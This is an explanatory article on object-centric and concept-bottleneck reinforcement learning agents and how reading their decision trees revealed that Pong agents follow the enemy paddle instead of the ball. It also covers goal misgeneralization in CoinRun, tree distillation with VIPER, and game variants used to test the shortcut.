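# Object-centric and concept-bottleneck reinforcement learning agents that expose shortcut goals

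## Reinforcement learning, shortcuts and concept bottlenecks

Object-centric and concept-bottleneck agents are reinforcement learning programs that choose their actions based on a short list of named quantities, such as the position of a ball or the distance between two paddles. Most reinforcement learning programs that play games use the raw pixels of the screen instead. Named quantities let a person see what a decision is based on. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used one such design in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* and found that agents trained on the Atari game Pong place their paddle based on the position of the enemy's paddle and largely ignore the ball. Those agents scored well, so the fault did not show in their scores.

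### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, learns by trial and error in an environment. At each time step the environment is in some state s (in a video game, roughly what the last few frames show). The agent picks an action a from a fixed set, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward r. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. Formally, π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in a given state. Training tries to make the return large, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

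G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, the value used in the Pong work, a point that arrives 100 steps later counts for a little over a third as much. The return contains no term for how the agent earns its reward, so two policies with the same return in training rank equally by this measure, even if the designers intended only one of them.

Most agents in this field learn by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The agent collects experience with its current policy, and a second estimator, the critic, predicts the return from each state. PPO then makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than the critic predicted. It clips each update to keep a single batch of experience from changing the action probabilities very much.

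### Atari games and their scores

The Arcade Learning Environment, which runs games written for the Atari 2600 console, is the most widely used benchmark for reinforcement learning. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the variety of the games, the modest computing power they need, and the fact that no experimenter designed them with a learning algorithm in mind. They also criticize the games' lack of variations, which means that researchers ordinarily train an agent on Pong and then test it on the same Pong. Such a test does not detect a policy that depends on an accidental feature of the game.

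Raw scores mean different things in different games, so papers usually convert them to a human-normalized score, on which random play is 0 and a reference human is 100:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

(Some authors leave out the factor of 100, so the human scores 1.) In Pong, the score is the agent's points minus the enemy's. Delfosse and colleagues report −20.7 for random play, 14.6 for the human and 17.5 for their concept-based agent. The agent's normalized score is therefore 100 × 38.2 / 35.3, or about 108, slightly better than the reference human.

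The score depends a good deal on which humans serve as the reference. The people who played Pong for the HackAtari study averaged −13.7, and with them as the reference the same agent would score about 546. The measure is useful for comparing agents that share a reference, but much less useful for drawing conclusions about human ability.

### Shortcuts and misgeneralized goals

A shortcut is a cue or rule that earns reward in training but fails when some incidental regularity of the training setting no longer holds. Image classifiers provide clear examples. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes one that was more likely to label a skin lesion malignant when the photograph contained a ruler. Another, trained on wolf pictures that all contained snow, called any animal in snow a wolf.

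An agent that acts over many steps can also fail through goal misgeneralization, in which it stays competent in a new setting but pursues a proxy goal that coincided with the designers' target goal during training. If a reward R expresses the target goal and R′ expresses the proxy, maximizing either one leads to much the same behavior in the training settings. In the new settings, maximizing R and maximizing R′ lead to different behavior, and the agent behaves like a maximizer of R′.

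In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct throughout, but the agent scores poorly on it once the setting changes. This differs from a badly written reward, under which the agent misbehaves and still scores highly.

Shah and colleagues also require that the agent could carry out the target goal in the new setting with only a little tuning, which excludes agents that merely break down. In their example, an agent earns reward by visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it learned to do by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent showed goal misgeneralization: it followed the new partner, skillfully avoiding obstacles but repeatedly incurring penalties that it could observe. The definition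 concerns only behavior and does not require the network to contain anything like a represented goal or a desire.

The HackAtari paper treats shortcut learning in reinforcement learning and goal misgeneralization as the same thing. They overlap, but describing a policy as following a cue is different from describing it as pursuing a goal, and an agent whose cue disappears may fail to act competently at all. Under the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization, that would be a capability failure caused by a shortcut, which could be what happens in Pong.

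### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin at the far right is the only source of reward. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. A program generates each level from a number, so there are practically unlimited new levels.

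Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this game for what they describe as the first empirical demonstration of the problem. They used PPO to train agents from pixels on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right end. When they then moved the coin to a random reachable place, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally passing the coin by. The variety of training levels did not prevent this, because every level had the coin at the right end.

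The paper's main figure shows the effect of displacing the coin in some of the training levels. Displacing it in just 2% of them greatly improved the results, and displacing it in more helped further. The figure also shows how often agents die or get stuck, which separates a loss of skill from a wrong goal. It includes a baseline for a policy that ignores the coin, since an agent running right will hit some coins by accident.

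In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with displaced coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right (55.50%). They think the difference plausibly reflects better avoidance of monsters and lava, and they observed the trained agent jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. Their paper promotes a proprietary algorithm, which looks better when the standard agent it is compared with is weak. Their rates also can't be compared with those from the original experiment, because they scored the runs differently.

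Shah and colleagues independently reproduced the effect with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. Training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level fixed the problem, even for coins placed far outside that range.

The remedy is easy for anyone who already suspects that the coin's position is the problem. Finding out what an agent pursues is harder. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit the CoinRun agent's behavior, so Langosco and colleagues had to build levels with an end wall that the character could pass through to tell them apart. The character went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases. But the critic assigned the highest value to standing at the wall, so the agent's policy and critic had learned different proxies. The researchers also drew attribution maps, which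 color the pixels that most influence a network's output. The critic's maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and did not show whether the coin mattered at all.

One also cannot reliably guess the proxy in advance. In another of their experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, report the opposite tendency. They trained 108 maze agents to seek colored shapes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to carry over more strongly than color, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. The agents' choices were fairly orderly, since a single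 ranking score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Their preferences seem to have real structure, but it depends on the training history and, judging by the two results together, on details of the setup.

### Concept bottlenecks

One alternative to probing a finished network from outside is to build it so that its intermediate steps have names. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea of this kind for image recognition. Their model has two parts:

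g: x → c, then f: c → y

The first part, g, turns the input x into a list c of concepts that people chose beforehand. The second part, f, computes the answer y from that list alone, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). In the medical example, x is an x-ray of a knee, c holds ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and y is the severity of arthritis on a four-grade scale. One can convert any standard network to this form by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. This requires somebody to annotate the training images with the concepts. On the x-rays, the two-part model was at least as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441.

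Since f receives only c, a person can inspect everything f uses to make a prediction. A radiologist can read the ten values behind a grade and change them. If the model mistook an image artifact for a bone spur, she can overwrite that value and f recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that fixing only two concepts per image reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

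This works only if y depends on x solely through c. If another path from x to y bypassed c, the network could keep using the bone spur after someone had edited it out of the list. The value labeled "bone spur" must also track actual bone spurs. In one model trained with little weight on concept accuracy, replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made the model's final predictions slightly worse.

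"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tests shortcuts directly, using bird photographs in which each species is pasted onto its own kind of background for training and the backgrounds are shuffled for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, and the best bottleneck models misclassified 48.2%. Concepts such as wing color and beak shape recur across species, and therefore across backgrounds, so they are less correlated with the background than species is. Both kinds of model had error rates of roughly 17 to 24% on the unaltered photographs, so the bottleneck prevented only part of the increase in error.

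Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts may not provide such robustness. The background was a shortcut outside the concept list, but a bottleneck can still exploit any listed concept that correlates with the answer, whether or not it causes the answer. Their hypothetical example is swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. In Pong, the enemy's paddle is a legitimate concept that a list of on-screen objects would naturally include.

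### From pixels to objects

An ordinary Atari agent receives four successive grayscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values, none of which represents an object such as a ball. The network has to infer from patterns of brightness that there is a ball, where it is, and, by comparing frames, which way it is moving. What it infers remains spread over its internal weights.

An object-centric agent instead receives a list of objects with their properties. In the Pong work, each entry gives the object's type, current and previous coordinates, height, width, color and orientation. Each number keeps the same meaning from one moment to the next, so a person can ask whether the policy uses the ball's vertical position, or delete the ball from the list and see what changes. For most of their experiments, Delfosse and colleagues took these values from the game's memory, which avoided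 the problem of recognizing objects in an image. But the policy cannot use anything the list omits, such as the walls of a maze.

A policy with readable inputs can still be unreadable, because a neural network can combine clean coordinates in ways that nobody can follow. The Successive Concept Bottleneck agents (SCoBots) in the Pong work therefore extend the bottleneck from objects to the relations between them and then to the choice of action. For such agents, the question is whether forcing a policy through named concepts reveals shortcuts that scores and attribution maps miss, and whether this helps anyone remove them. Revealing a shortcut does not guarantee that someone can remove it, because whoever repairs the agent still has to know which concepts it should use.

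## How a concept-bottleneck agent turns a screen into an action

A SCoBot computes each action in three steps. An object extractor, ω, turns the last few frames into a list of objects. A relation extractor, μ, computes distances, velocities and similar quantities from that list. An action selector, ρ, then picks an action using those quantities alone. Delfosse and colleagues write the chain as follows, with each function on its arrow:

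s —ω→ Ω —μ→ Γ —ρ→ a

The state s is the recent frames, Ω is the object list, Γ is the vector of relations and a is the action. A pixel agent maps s to a with a single network. In a SCoBot, Ω and Γ are both concept bottlenecks, and the action selector ρ never receives the frames. Some earlier concept-based agents had a side channel that carried unnamed information past the concepts to the action selector. Delfosse and colleagues left this channel out to keep the decisions understandable.

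### The objects and the relations

Any object detector can serve as ω, and its designers can train it separately from the rest of the agent. In the main experiments the tool that read the objects from the game's memory was OCAtari, whose detections are almost perfect. (A later section deals with detectors that learn from pixels.)

The relation extractor does not learn anything. It applies a fixed set of functions, F, which people write beforehand and can change. Each function takes one or more objects and returns one or more numbers:

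| Function | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Directed distance | The gap between two objects along the x axis or the y axis, with its sign |
| Euclidean distance | The straight-line distance between two objects |
| Velocity | An object's displacement since the previous step, as two numbers |
| Speed | The length of that displacement, in pixels per step |
| Trajectory | The projection of one object onto another object's line of travel |
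| Center | The midpoint of the shortest line between two objects |
| Color | The name of the color category an object belongs to |
| Closest k | A filter that keeps only the k objects nearest to the player |

F can also contain the identity function, which copies a property, such as the ball's height on the screen, straight into Γ. The length of Γ is the total number of outputs from all the functions in F.

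The vector Γ can get long because functions of two objects apply to every pair, and twenty objects make 190 pairs. Unpruned SCoBots took 12 hours 27 minutes to train on average, compared with 10 hours 47 minutes for pixel agents, and more than 25 hours in Seaquest, a game with many objects. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the delay to their code, which computes the concept values one after another on an ordinary processor. A person can shorten the vector by pruning, and the pruned agents trained in 7 hours 35 minutes on average.

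### One Pong frame, worked through

The coordinates and the decision tree in this example are made up. In Atari games y counts downward from the top of the screen, so a smaller y is higher up. The agent's paddle is on the right and the enemy's is on the left. Suppose that ω outputs this list, with each position measured at the middle of the object:

| Object | Position now (x, y) | One step earlier (x, y) |
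|---|---|---|
| Player | 140, 110 | 140, 110 |
| Enemy | 16, 88 | 16, 91 |
| Ball | 90, 86 | 86, 89 |

The relation extractor now fills in Γ. Taking a directed distance as the second object's coordinate minus the first's, some of the entries are:

- vertical distance from player to ball: 86 − 110 = −24
- horizontal distance from player to ball: 90 − 140 = −50
- Euclidean distance from player to ball: √(50² + 24²) ≈ 55.5
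- vertical distance from player to enemy: 88 − 110 = −22
- velocity of the ball: (90 − 86, 86 − 89) = (4, −3)
- speed of the ball: √(4² + 3²) = 5

The action selector is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that each compare one entry of Γ with a constant. Suppose the first test is whether the ball's horizontal velocity is above 0. It is 4, so the ball is approaching. The next test on that branch is whether the vertical distance from player to ball is below −8. It is −24, so the path ends at the action "up", which the emulator calls RIGHT in Pong. The agent therefore chooses "up" because the ball is approaching and is more than 8 pixels above the middle of the paddle. If the ball had been at y = 112, the distance would have been 2 and the path would have continued to another test.

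A tree that used the enemy's distance in the second test would also have chosen "up", since −22 is below −8. In this frame, an observer could tell the two trees apart by reading their tests but not by watching the paddle.

The published trees can be read the same way. In Skiing, the player steers between pairs of flags. In one state, the SCoBot turned right because the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag was greater than 15 pixels.

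### Training a network first

PPO changes a policy in small steps, which works for a neural network because a small change in a weight changes the output only slightly. A decision tree can't gradually change which quantity it tests, such as from the ball's distance to the enemy's. Delfosse and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to select actions, then convert it into a tree.

The network receives Γ and has two hidden layers of 64 units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A second network of the same size is the critic. The researchers trained the agent three times per game with different random seeds. Each run lasted 20 million frames and used eight copies of the game in parallel. They evaluated the agent every 500,000 frames and kept the best version for a final test of 20 episodes per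 run. The SCoBots had a starting learning rate of 0.001, four times that of the pixel agents.

Delfosse and colleagues motivate the conversion partly by noting that networks with units of this kind are mathematically equivalent to decision trees. But an exact translation could be enormous, because each of the 128 hidden units can be on or off. In practice they use distillation, which produces a much smaller tree that approximates the network. The agent then uses this tree as its policy. Reading the tree shows exactly how it makes its decisions, but gives only indirect evidence about the original network.

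### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed the distillation algorithm, VIPER. The obvious way to distill a policy is to record the network (the teacher) playing, and fit a tree that predicts its actions. The trouble is that the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to situations that a skilled teacher never gets into and for which the tree has no examples. An older algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the student play and asking the teacher what it would have done. VIPER adds a weighting of the examples:

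1. Start with an empty dataset D, and let the teacher play the first round.
2. Play M games with the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each state with the action that the teacher would choose there, and add these examples to D.
4. Draw a new sample from D, in which states where a mistake is costly appear more often.
5. Fit a decision tree to the sample. This tree plays the next round.
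6. After N rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s in the fourth step is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the teacher expects from s, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in s and then following the teacher. The weight is thus the loss from taking the worst action. Say the ball is about to reach the paddle, and the best and worst actions are worth 0.9 and −0.9. The weight is 1.8. If the ball is flying away and the actions are worth 0.50 and 0.48, it is 0.02, so the first state is 90 times as likely to enter the sample. (These numbers are also made up.)

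Bastani and colleagues show why counting disagreements with the teacher can badly misjudge a policy. In a small example, one policy differs from the teacher only at the step that leads to the reward, and earns nothing. Another differs at almost every step but reaches a different reward that is nearly as large. The paper also proves that weighting disagreements by how much reward each one loses gives a better guarantee on the student's performance. However, the proof assumes a convex loss, and fitting a decision tree is not a convex problem, so VIPER is a heuristic.

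SCoBots are trained with PPO, which does not learn Q-values. For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues replace the Q-value with the logarithm of each action's probability. If the teacher always takes its most probable action, the weight becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest action probabilities. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a weight of about 4.6, and probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give about 0.3. A large weight shows that the teacher gives some action a relatively low probability, which does not necessarily mean that taking that action would lose much reward.

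The weighting made a large difference in their own test on Atari Pong, where VIPER needed 769 nodes (tests and final actions together) to win every game 21–0 and DAGGER needed 7,967. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues could not reproduce this advantage in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In their experiments on the standard Atari version of Pong, trees of the same size did about equally well with and without the weighting. They suggest that the logarithm may be a poor substitute for real Q-values, or that the difference comes from the kind of tests in their trees or from how they limited tree size. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the separate criticism that VIPER's trees are not the best available for their size.

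A tree with 769 nodes is too large for a person to take in as a whole. But if it is reasonably balanced, it reaches any of its 385 final actions in about nine tests, so a person can still check one decision at a time. Delfosse and colleagues show their trees as paths through individual states, and list shallower trees as future work. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees so that a computer could prove things about them. For a simplified Pong without an opponent, a solver found that their 31-node tree could miss balls near the edge of the screen. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses.

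The inputs to their Atari Pong tree were the ball's position and velocity and the motion of the agent's own paddle. They did not include the enemy's paddle, so the tree could not have used the shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues later found. Its perfect score is good evidence that the ball is enough to play Pong well, at least under that experiment's emulator settings.

### Why a tree needs relations more than a network does

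To test how much the relation extractor contributes, Delfosse and colleagues removed it and gave the action selector only the object properties. This significantly affected the neural action selectors in one of nine games, Seaquest, while the tree-based ones did worse in six.

A neural network can compute a relation that is missing from its inputs, but a decision tree cannot do so easily. A single hidden unit with weights of 1 and −1 on two inputs computes the ball's height minus the paddle's height. Each test in a tree compares one input with a constant, so it can check whether the ball is above y = 100, but it can check whether the ball is above the paddle only if the difference between their heights is already an input.

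Without an entry for the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle, the tree has to approximate the comparison. On a graph of the ball's height against the paddle's, the boundary between "ball above" and "ball below" is a diagonal line. Tests of single entries can only cut the graph vertically or horizontally, so the tree has to follow the diagonal with a staircase. The paddle in Pong is 16 pixels tall and moves over a range of 156 pixels, so a staircase that stays within half a paddle of the diagonal needs about ten steps, or 19 tests, in place of one test of the vertical distance. Those 19 tests would also be hard to recognize as a comparison between the ball and the paddle.

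Kohler and colleagues found the same thing by adding differences between features to trees that lacked them. They plotted the decisions of a PPO network in Pong and saw diagonal boundaries. When they let their trees test the difference between any two features, the trees came close to the network's scores in most Atari games, while trees restricted to single features did not. But their trees had at most 64 nodes. The 769-node tree from the VIPER experiment played perfectly using only single-feature tests, so in Pong the restriction seems to increase the number of nodes a tree needs without limiting how well it can play.

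This process depends on F containing the relations the game requires. If nobody wrote one of them down, the tree has to approximate it from the entries in F.

### Scores in nine games

The table gives the average scores that Delfosse and colleagues report. In "guided" SCoBots, a person has pruned concepts or added rewards. v4 and v5 are two versions of the game environments.

| Game | SCoBot, guided (v5) | SCoBot, unguided (v5) | Pixel agent (v5) | Pixel agent (v4) | Random | Human |
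|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137.4 | 106.6 | 102.2 | 51.4 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 97.1 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 13,297 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 20.9 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 1,262 | 68 | 20,182 |
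| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −22,983 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as pixel agents in all nine games and slightly better in five: Asterix, Boxing, Kangaroo, Seaquest and Tennis. This conclusion fits the unguided agents better than the guided ones. In Boxing, the guided SCoBot scored 69.0 and the pixel agent 90.3, a larger gap than the variation between runs would suggest. The unguided agents are also fairer to compare with pixel agents, because the guided ones received extra rewards in Kangaroo and Skiing.

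The unguided SCoBots score far higher than the pixel agents on v5 in Asterix and Kangaroo, and close to them in most of the other games. In Skiing, both average the same score, which is worse than random play. With three training runs per game, the small differences do not mean much.

The pixel agents' scores differ greatly between versions. In Kangaroo they averaged 790 on v5 and 13,297 on v4, about 17 times as much. The v4 score was also about five times as high in Asterix, but it was lower in Bowling. The agents' v4 scores match or exceed those from the original PPO paper in eight of the nine games, so a faulty implementation is unlikely to explain the low v5 scores.

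Several settings changed at once between v4 and v5. On v5, the emulator repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time instead of the one it chose, which is meant to keep agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. Delfosse and colleagues report that each action also lasts five frames instead of four. The v4 agents trained with reward clipping, which limits the size of each reward. The SCoBots trained without it, so the researchers also turned it off for the v5 pixel agents to keep the comparison even. That is reasonable, but it may have handicapped the pixel agents in games with large rewards, such as Kangaroo. Turning off clipping can't explain the difference in Pong, where every reward is already 1 or −1.

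The SCoBots therefore match the pixel agents on v5 without reward clipping. The table has no v4 scores for SCoBots, so we can't tell from it which kind of agent would do better under the older settings. The SCoBots also had an advantage because they received object lists from the game's memory, while the pixel agents had to learn to extract visual information from the screen. This matters less for the Pong shortcut, because both kinds of agent beat the game's built-in opponent by a wide margin. The shortcut is therefore not just a result of failing to learn the game.

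### Rules, programs and equations

Action selectors other than decision trees can also be readable. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), for instance, keeps the SCoBot chain but uses a set of rules for ρ and combines it with a learned object extractor. Three other designs differ more in how they represent a policy.

NUDGE, which Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction*, uses weighted logical rules. In a game where the player needs a key, one rule is to go right if the agent does not have the key and the key is to its right. Conditions can be partly true, so an object detector might give "these two objects are close" a value of 0.3. NUDGE combines these values with the rule weights to get a probability for each action.

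The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of objects and relations, so NUDGE uses a trained network to narrow the search. It starts from simple rules, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the rules whose actions best match the network's. It then trains the rule weights on the game's reward, using a neural critic, whereas a VIPER tree learns only to imitate its teacher.

Each relation in the rules needs a definition, and Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRAIL* that the right one varies by game. In Kangaroo, being "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder, while in Seaquest a diver can count as "to the right" at any height. The GRAIL agents start with generic definitions from a language model and learn the game-specific meanings from the reward. A SCoBot has the same difficulty because its directed distances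 are defined the same way in every game.

INTERPRETER, the method of Kohler and colleagues, distills a network into a tree and prints it as a short Python program. It drops features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong, and adds the pairwise differences described above. Its 64-node programs matched or beat the networks they were distilled from in six of eight Atari games. The published Pong program has six conditions and scores 15.5. Most of the conditions concern the ball, but one tests the enemy's vertical position. Anyone who can program can change that line, and the section on repairs discusses whether such edits work.

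INSIGHT, from *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (2024), represents the policy as equations over object coordinates, which it learns to extract from images. A language model then explains the equations in plain language. INSIGHT outperformed earlier agents of this type on nine Atari games and a driving task, but its developers did not measure whether the explanations are accurate. Kohler and colleagues suspect that a language model will draw on prior knowledge of a game instead of analyzing the policy's polynomials. That would be a serious problem in Pong, where the model could give the expected explanation, that the paddle follows the ball, for an agent that actually follows the enemy.

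Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from INTERPRETER, NUDGE, INSIGHT and SCoBots. INTERPRETER ranked first for explainability, interpretability and trust, and NUDGE ranked second. This is weak evidence about the SCoBots described here, because the survey showed the SCoBot policy as a long list of rules rather than a tree. The researchers also told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully. The ratings reflect how readable each policy looked, and no question tested whether participants could tell what the agent was following.

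## How agents in Pong were found to follow the enemy paddle

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut by reading the path an unguided SCoBot took through its decision tree. In the game state they examined, the agent chose its action based on the vertical distance between the two paddles. Its inputs also included the vertical distance between its own paddle and the ball, which a person would presumably use to return the ball. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent largely ignores the ball's position.

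A single path is limited evidence, because other states can lead to other tests. But this path suggested that the agent keeps its paddle roughly level with the enemy's, a hypothesis the researchers could check against the game.

### The enemy follows the ball

The hypothesis seems odd because the enemy's paddle is on the opposite side of the screen from where the agent has to meet the ball, so the researchers looked more closely at how the enemy moves. They saw that it follows the ball's vertical position with a small delay. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), the enemy moves up if the ball is above its paddle and down if the ball is below it. The games' source code is proprietary, so researchers have to work out such rules from the screen and the emulated console's memory.

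To measure how closely the enemy follows the ball, Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every 10 frames. They calculated three correlation coefficients from the resulting 10,000 pairs:

- Pearson's coefficient, which measures how close the pairs come to lying on a straight line, was 0.996.
- Spearman's coefficient, which is the same calculation on the ranks of the heights, was 0.995.
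- Kendall's coefficient, which compares the recorded moments two at a time, was 0.964. This means that if the ball is higher at one of two moments, the enemy's paddle is also higher at that moment in about 98% of cases.

These figures are for random play, in which the agent rarely returns the ball. A trained agent wins points with steep shots that the enemy fails to reach. At those moments the enemy's paddle is not level with the ball, so the correlation is probably somewhat lower during skilled play.

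### How little the shortcut costs

Training hardly penalizes an agent for relying on the enemy, because the resulting error is small compared with the paddle. Suppose the agent estimates the ball's height from the enemy's height using the best-fitting straight line. The typical error of this estimate (its standard deviation) is

σ(error) = σ(ball) × √(1 − r²)

where r is Pearson's coefficient and σ(ball) is the standard deviation of the ball's height. At r = 0.996 the square root is about 0.089, so the error is about 9% of the ball's own spread.

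Converting this to pixels depends on how much the ball's height varies. If the height is uniform over the same 156 pixels as the agent's paddle, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or about 45 pixels, and the error's standard deviation is about 4 pixels. The 16-pixel paddle extends 8 pixels above and below its middle, so a paddle centered on the estimate would meet the ball whenever the error is within two standard deviations, which is about 95% of the time if the errors are normally distributed.

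The enemy easily catches flat shots, so the agent needs a steep shot to win a point. It gets one by hitting the ball with the outer 3 pixels at either end of its paddle, though Delfosse and colleagues found that the enemy still catches about 22% of steep shots. Suppose the agent's errors were normally distributed, at 4 pixels. Each time the ball arrived, the agent would have about a 17% chance of hitting it with one of these outer parts and about a 13% chance of winning the point that way. It would have about a 5% chance of missing the ball and losing the point. It would therefore win nearly three points for each one it lost, for a final score of about 21 to 8.

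So an agent could win comfortably just by copying the enemy paddle's vertical position. The unguided SCoBots did somewhat better than this rough estimate, winning by about 17 points on average. They may have some ability to place their shots, or their errors may be distributed differently.

Usually, when the ball approaches, the agent can hit it by following either the ball or the enemy paddle. The reward therefore contains very little information about which one the network should follow.

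An agent that uses the ball directly has a slight advantage over one that relies on the enemy's paddle, because it avoids the 4-pixel error. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents prefer the paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, making the paddle a potentially more reliable cue, but they do not report an experiment that tests this. The explanation also may not fully account for their SCoBots, which received object positions from the game's memory. Flickering would affect those agents only if the extraction tool left the ball off the list whenever the game did not draw it. Pixel agents do see the flickering, but they receive four frames at a time, so a ball missing from one frame may be visible in another.

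### Cause and effect in Pong

While the ball is on its way to the agent, the causal relations are as follows:

enemy's height ← ball's height → point ← agent's height

The ball's height affects the enemy's height because the enemy moves toward the ball. The heights of the ball and the agent's paddle together affect who wins the point, because the agent loses the point if its paddle misses the ball. Moving the enemy's paddle at this stage would not change where the ball arrives. The enemy's height predicts the right place for the agent's paddle only because both depend on the ball.

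In ordinary Pong, the enemy paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can play any number of games without learning that only the ball matters and the paddle is just reacting to it. To separate the two cues, researchers have to change the game so that the enemy stops following the ball or the agent cannot see the enemy.

The enemy's position does matter after the agent returns the ball, because it determines whether the enemy can reach the shot. A skilled player might look at the enemy's paddle in order to aim away from it. A policy can therefore reasonably use the enemy's position, but not as a substitute for the ball's position.

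### Hiding the enemy

Delfosse and colleagues took agents trained on ordinary Pong and tested them, without further training, on NoEnemy, a version in which the enemy is invisible but still plays. The scores of both the pixel agents and the SCoBots fell to the level of random play, which means losing almost every game 21 to 0. Pixel agents trained with DQN (Deep Q-Network, an older algorithm that estimates the value of each action and takes the best one) had similar drops. One of these agents completely outplayed the enemy in ordinary Pong but could not return the ball once the enemy was invisible.

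SCoBots that never receive the enemy's position can play NoEnemy (the next section describes this repair). The drop therefore shows that the original agents depended in some way on seeing the enemy, but not that they were following it.

Hiding an object also gives the policy an input that never occurred in training. A SCoBot's list of relations has a fixed length, so the enemy's entries still need a value when it is hidden, and the SCoBots paper does not specify that value. A value of zero would place the enemy at the top of the screen. With the agent's paddle at height 110, the vertical distance to the enemy would then be −110. If the tree moves up whenever this distance is strongly negative, the agent would push its paddle to the top and leave it there. A tree that relied mostly on the ball could fail in the same way if it checked the distance to the enemy early in its decision path.

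Pixel agents have a similar problem, since they have never seen a Pong screen with only one paddle. They can also be very sensitive to changes in appearance that have nothing to do with strategy. When Blüml and colleagues changed the color of the player's character in Boxing to red, PPO agents' average score fell from 99 to −1. A collapse in score on NoEnemy could partly reflect this sensitivity.

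### Freezing the enemy

LazyEnemy avoids the problem by keeping the enemy visible. After the enemy returns the ball, its paddle does not move until the agent hits the ball back. Each object is still in a place where the agent has often seen it, and only the combination of positions is unusual.

Since the source code is not available, researchers make this change by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues explain that the game stores the height of the enemy's paddle in two memory cells, 21 and 50. Writing to cell 50 has no lasting effect because the game replaces the value at the next step, but writing to cell 21 changes the enemy's behavior. Their program compares the ball's current and previous positions at each step. If the ball is moving toward the agent, the program resets the enemy's paddle to the height at which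 the paddle touched the ball. Blüml and colleagues describe a similar method that reads the ball's direction from the memory cell for its horizontal speed.

The made-up frame from the previous section shows how this separates the two policies. The ball was at y = 86 (y increases downward), moving up 3 pixels for every 4 pixels to the right, and the enemy was almost level with it at y = 88. Tracing the ball's path back to the enemy's side of the screen gives y of about 142, which is where the enemy's paddle would still be in LazyEnemy. The agent's paddle is at y = 110, so the ball is 24 pixels above it and the enemy is 32 pixels below it. An agent that follows the ball still moves up, but one that follows the enemy now moves down.

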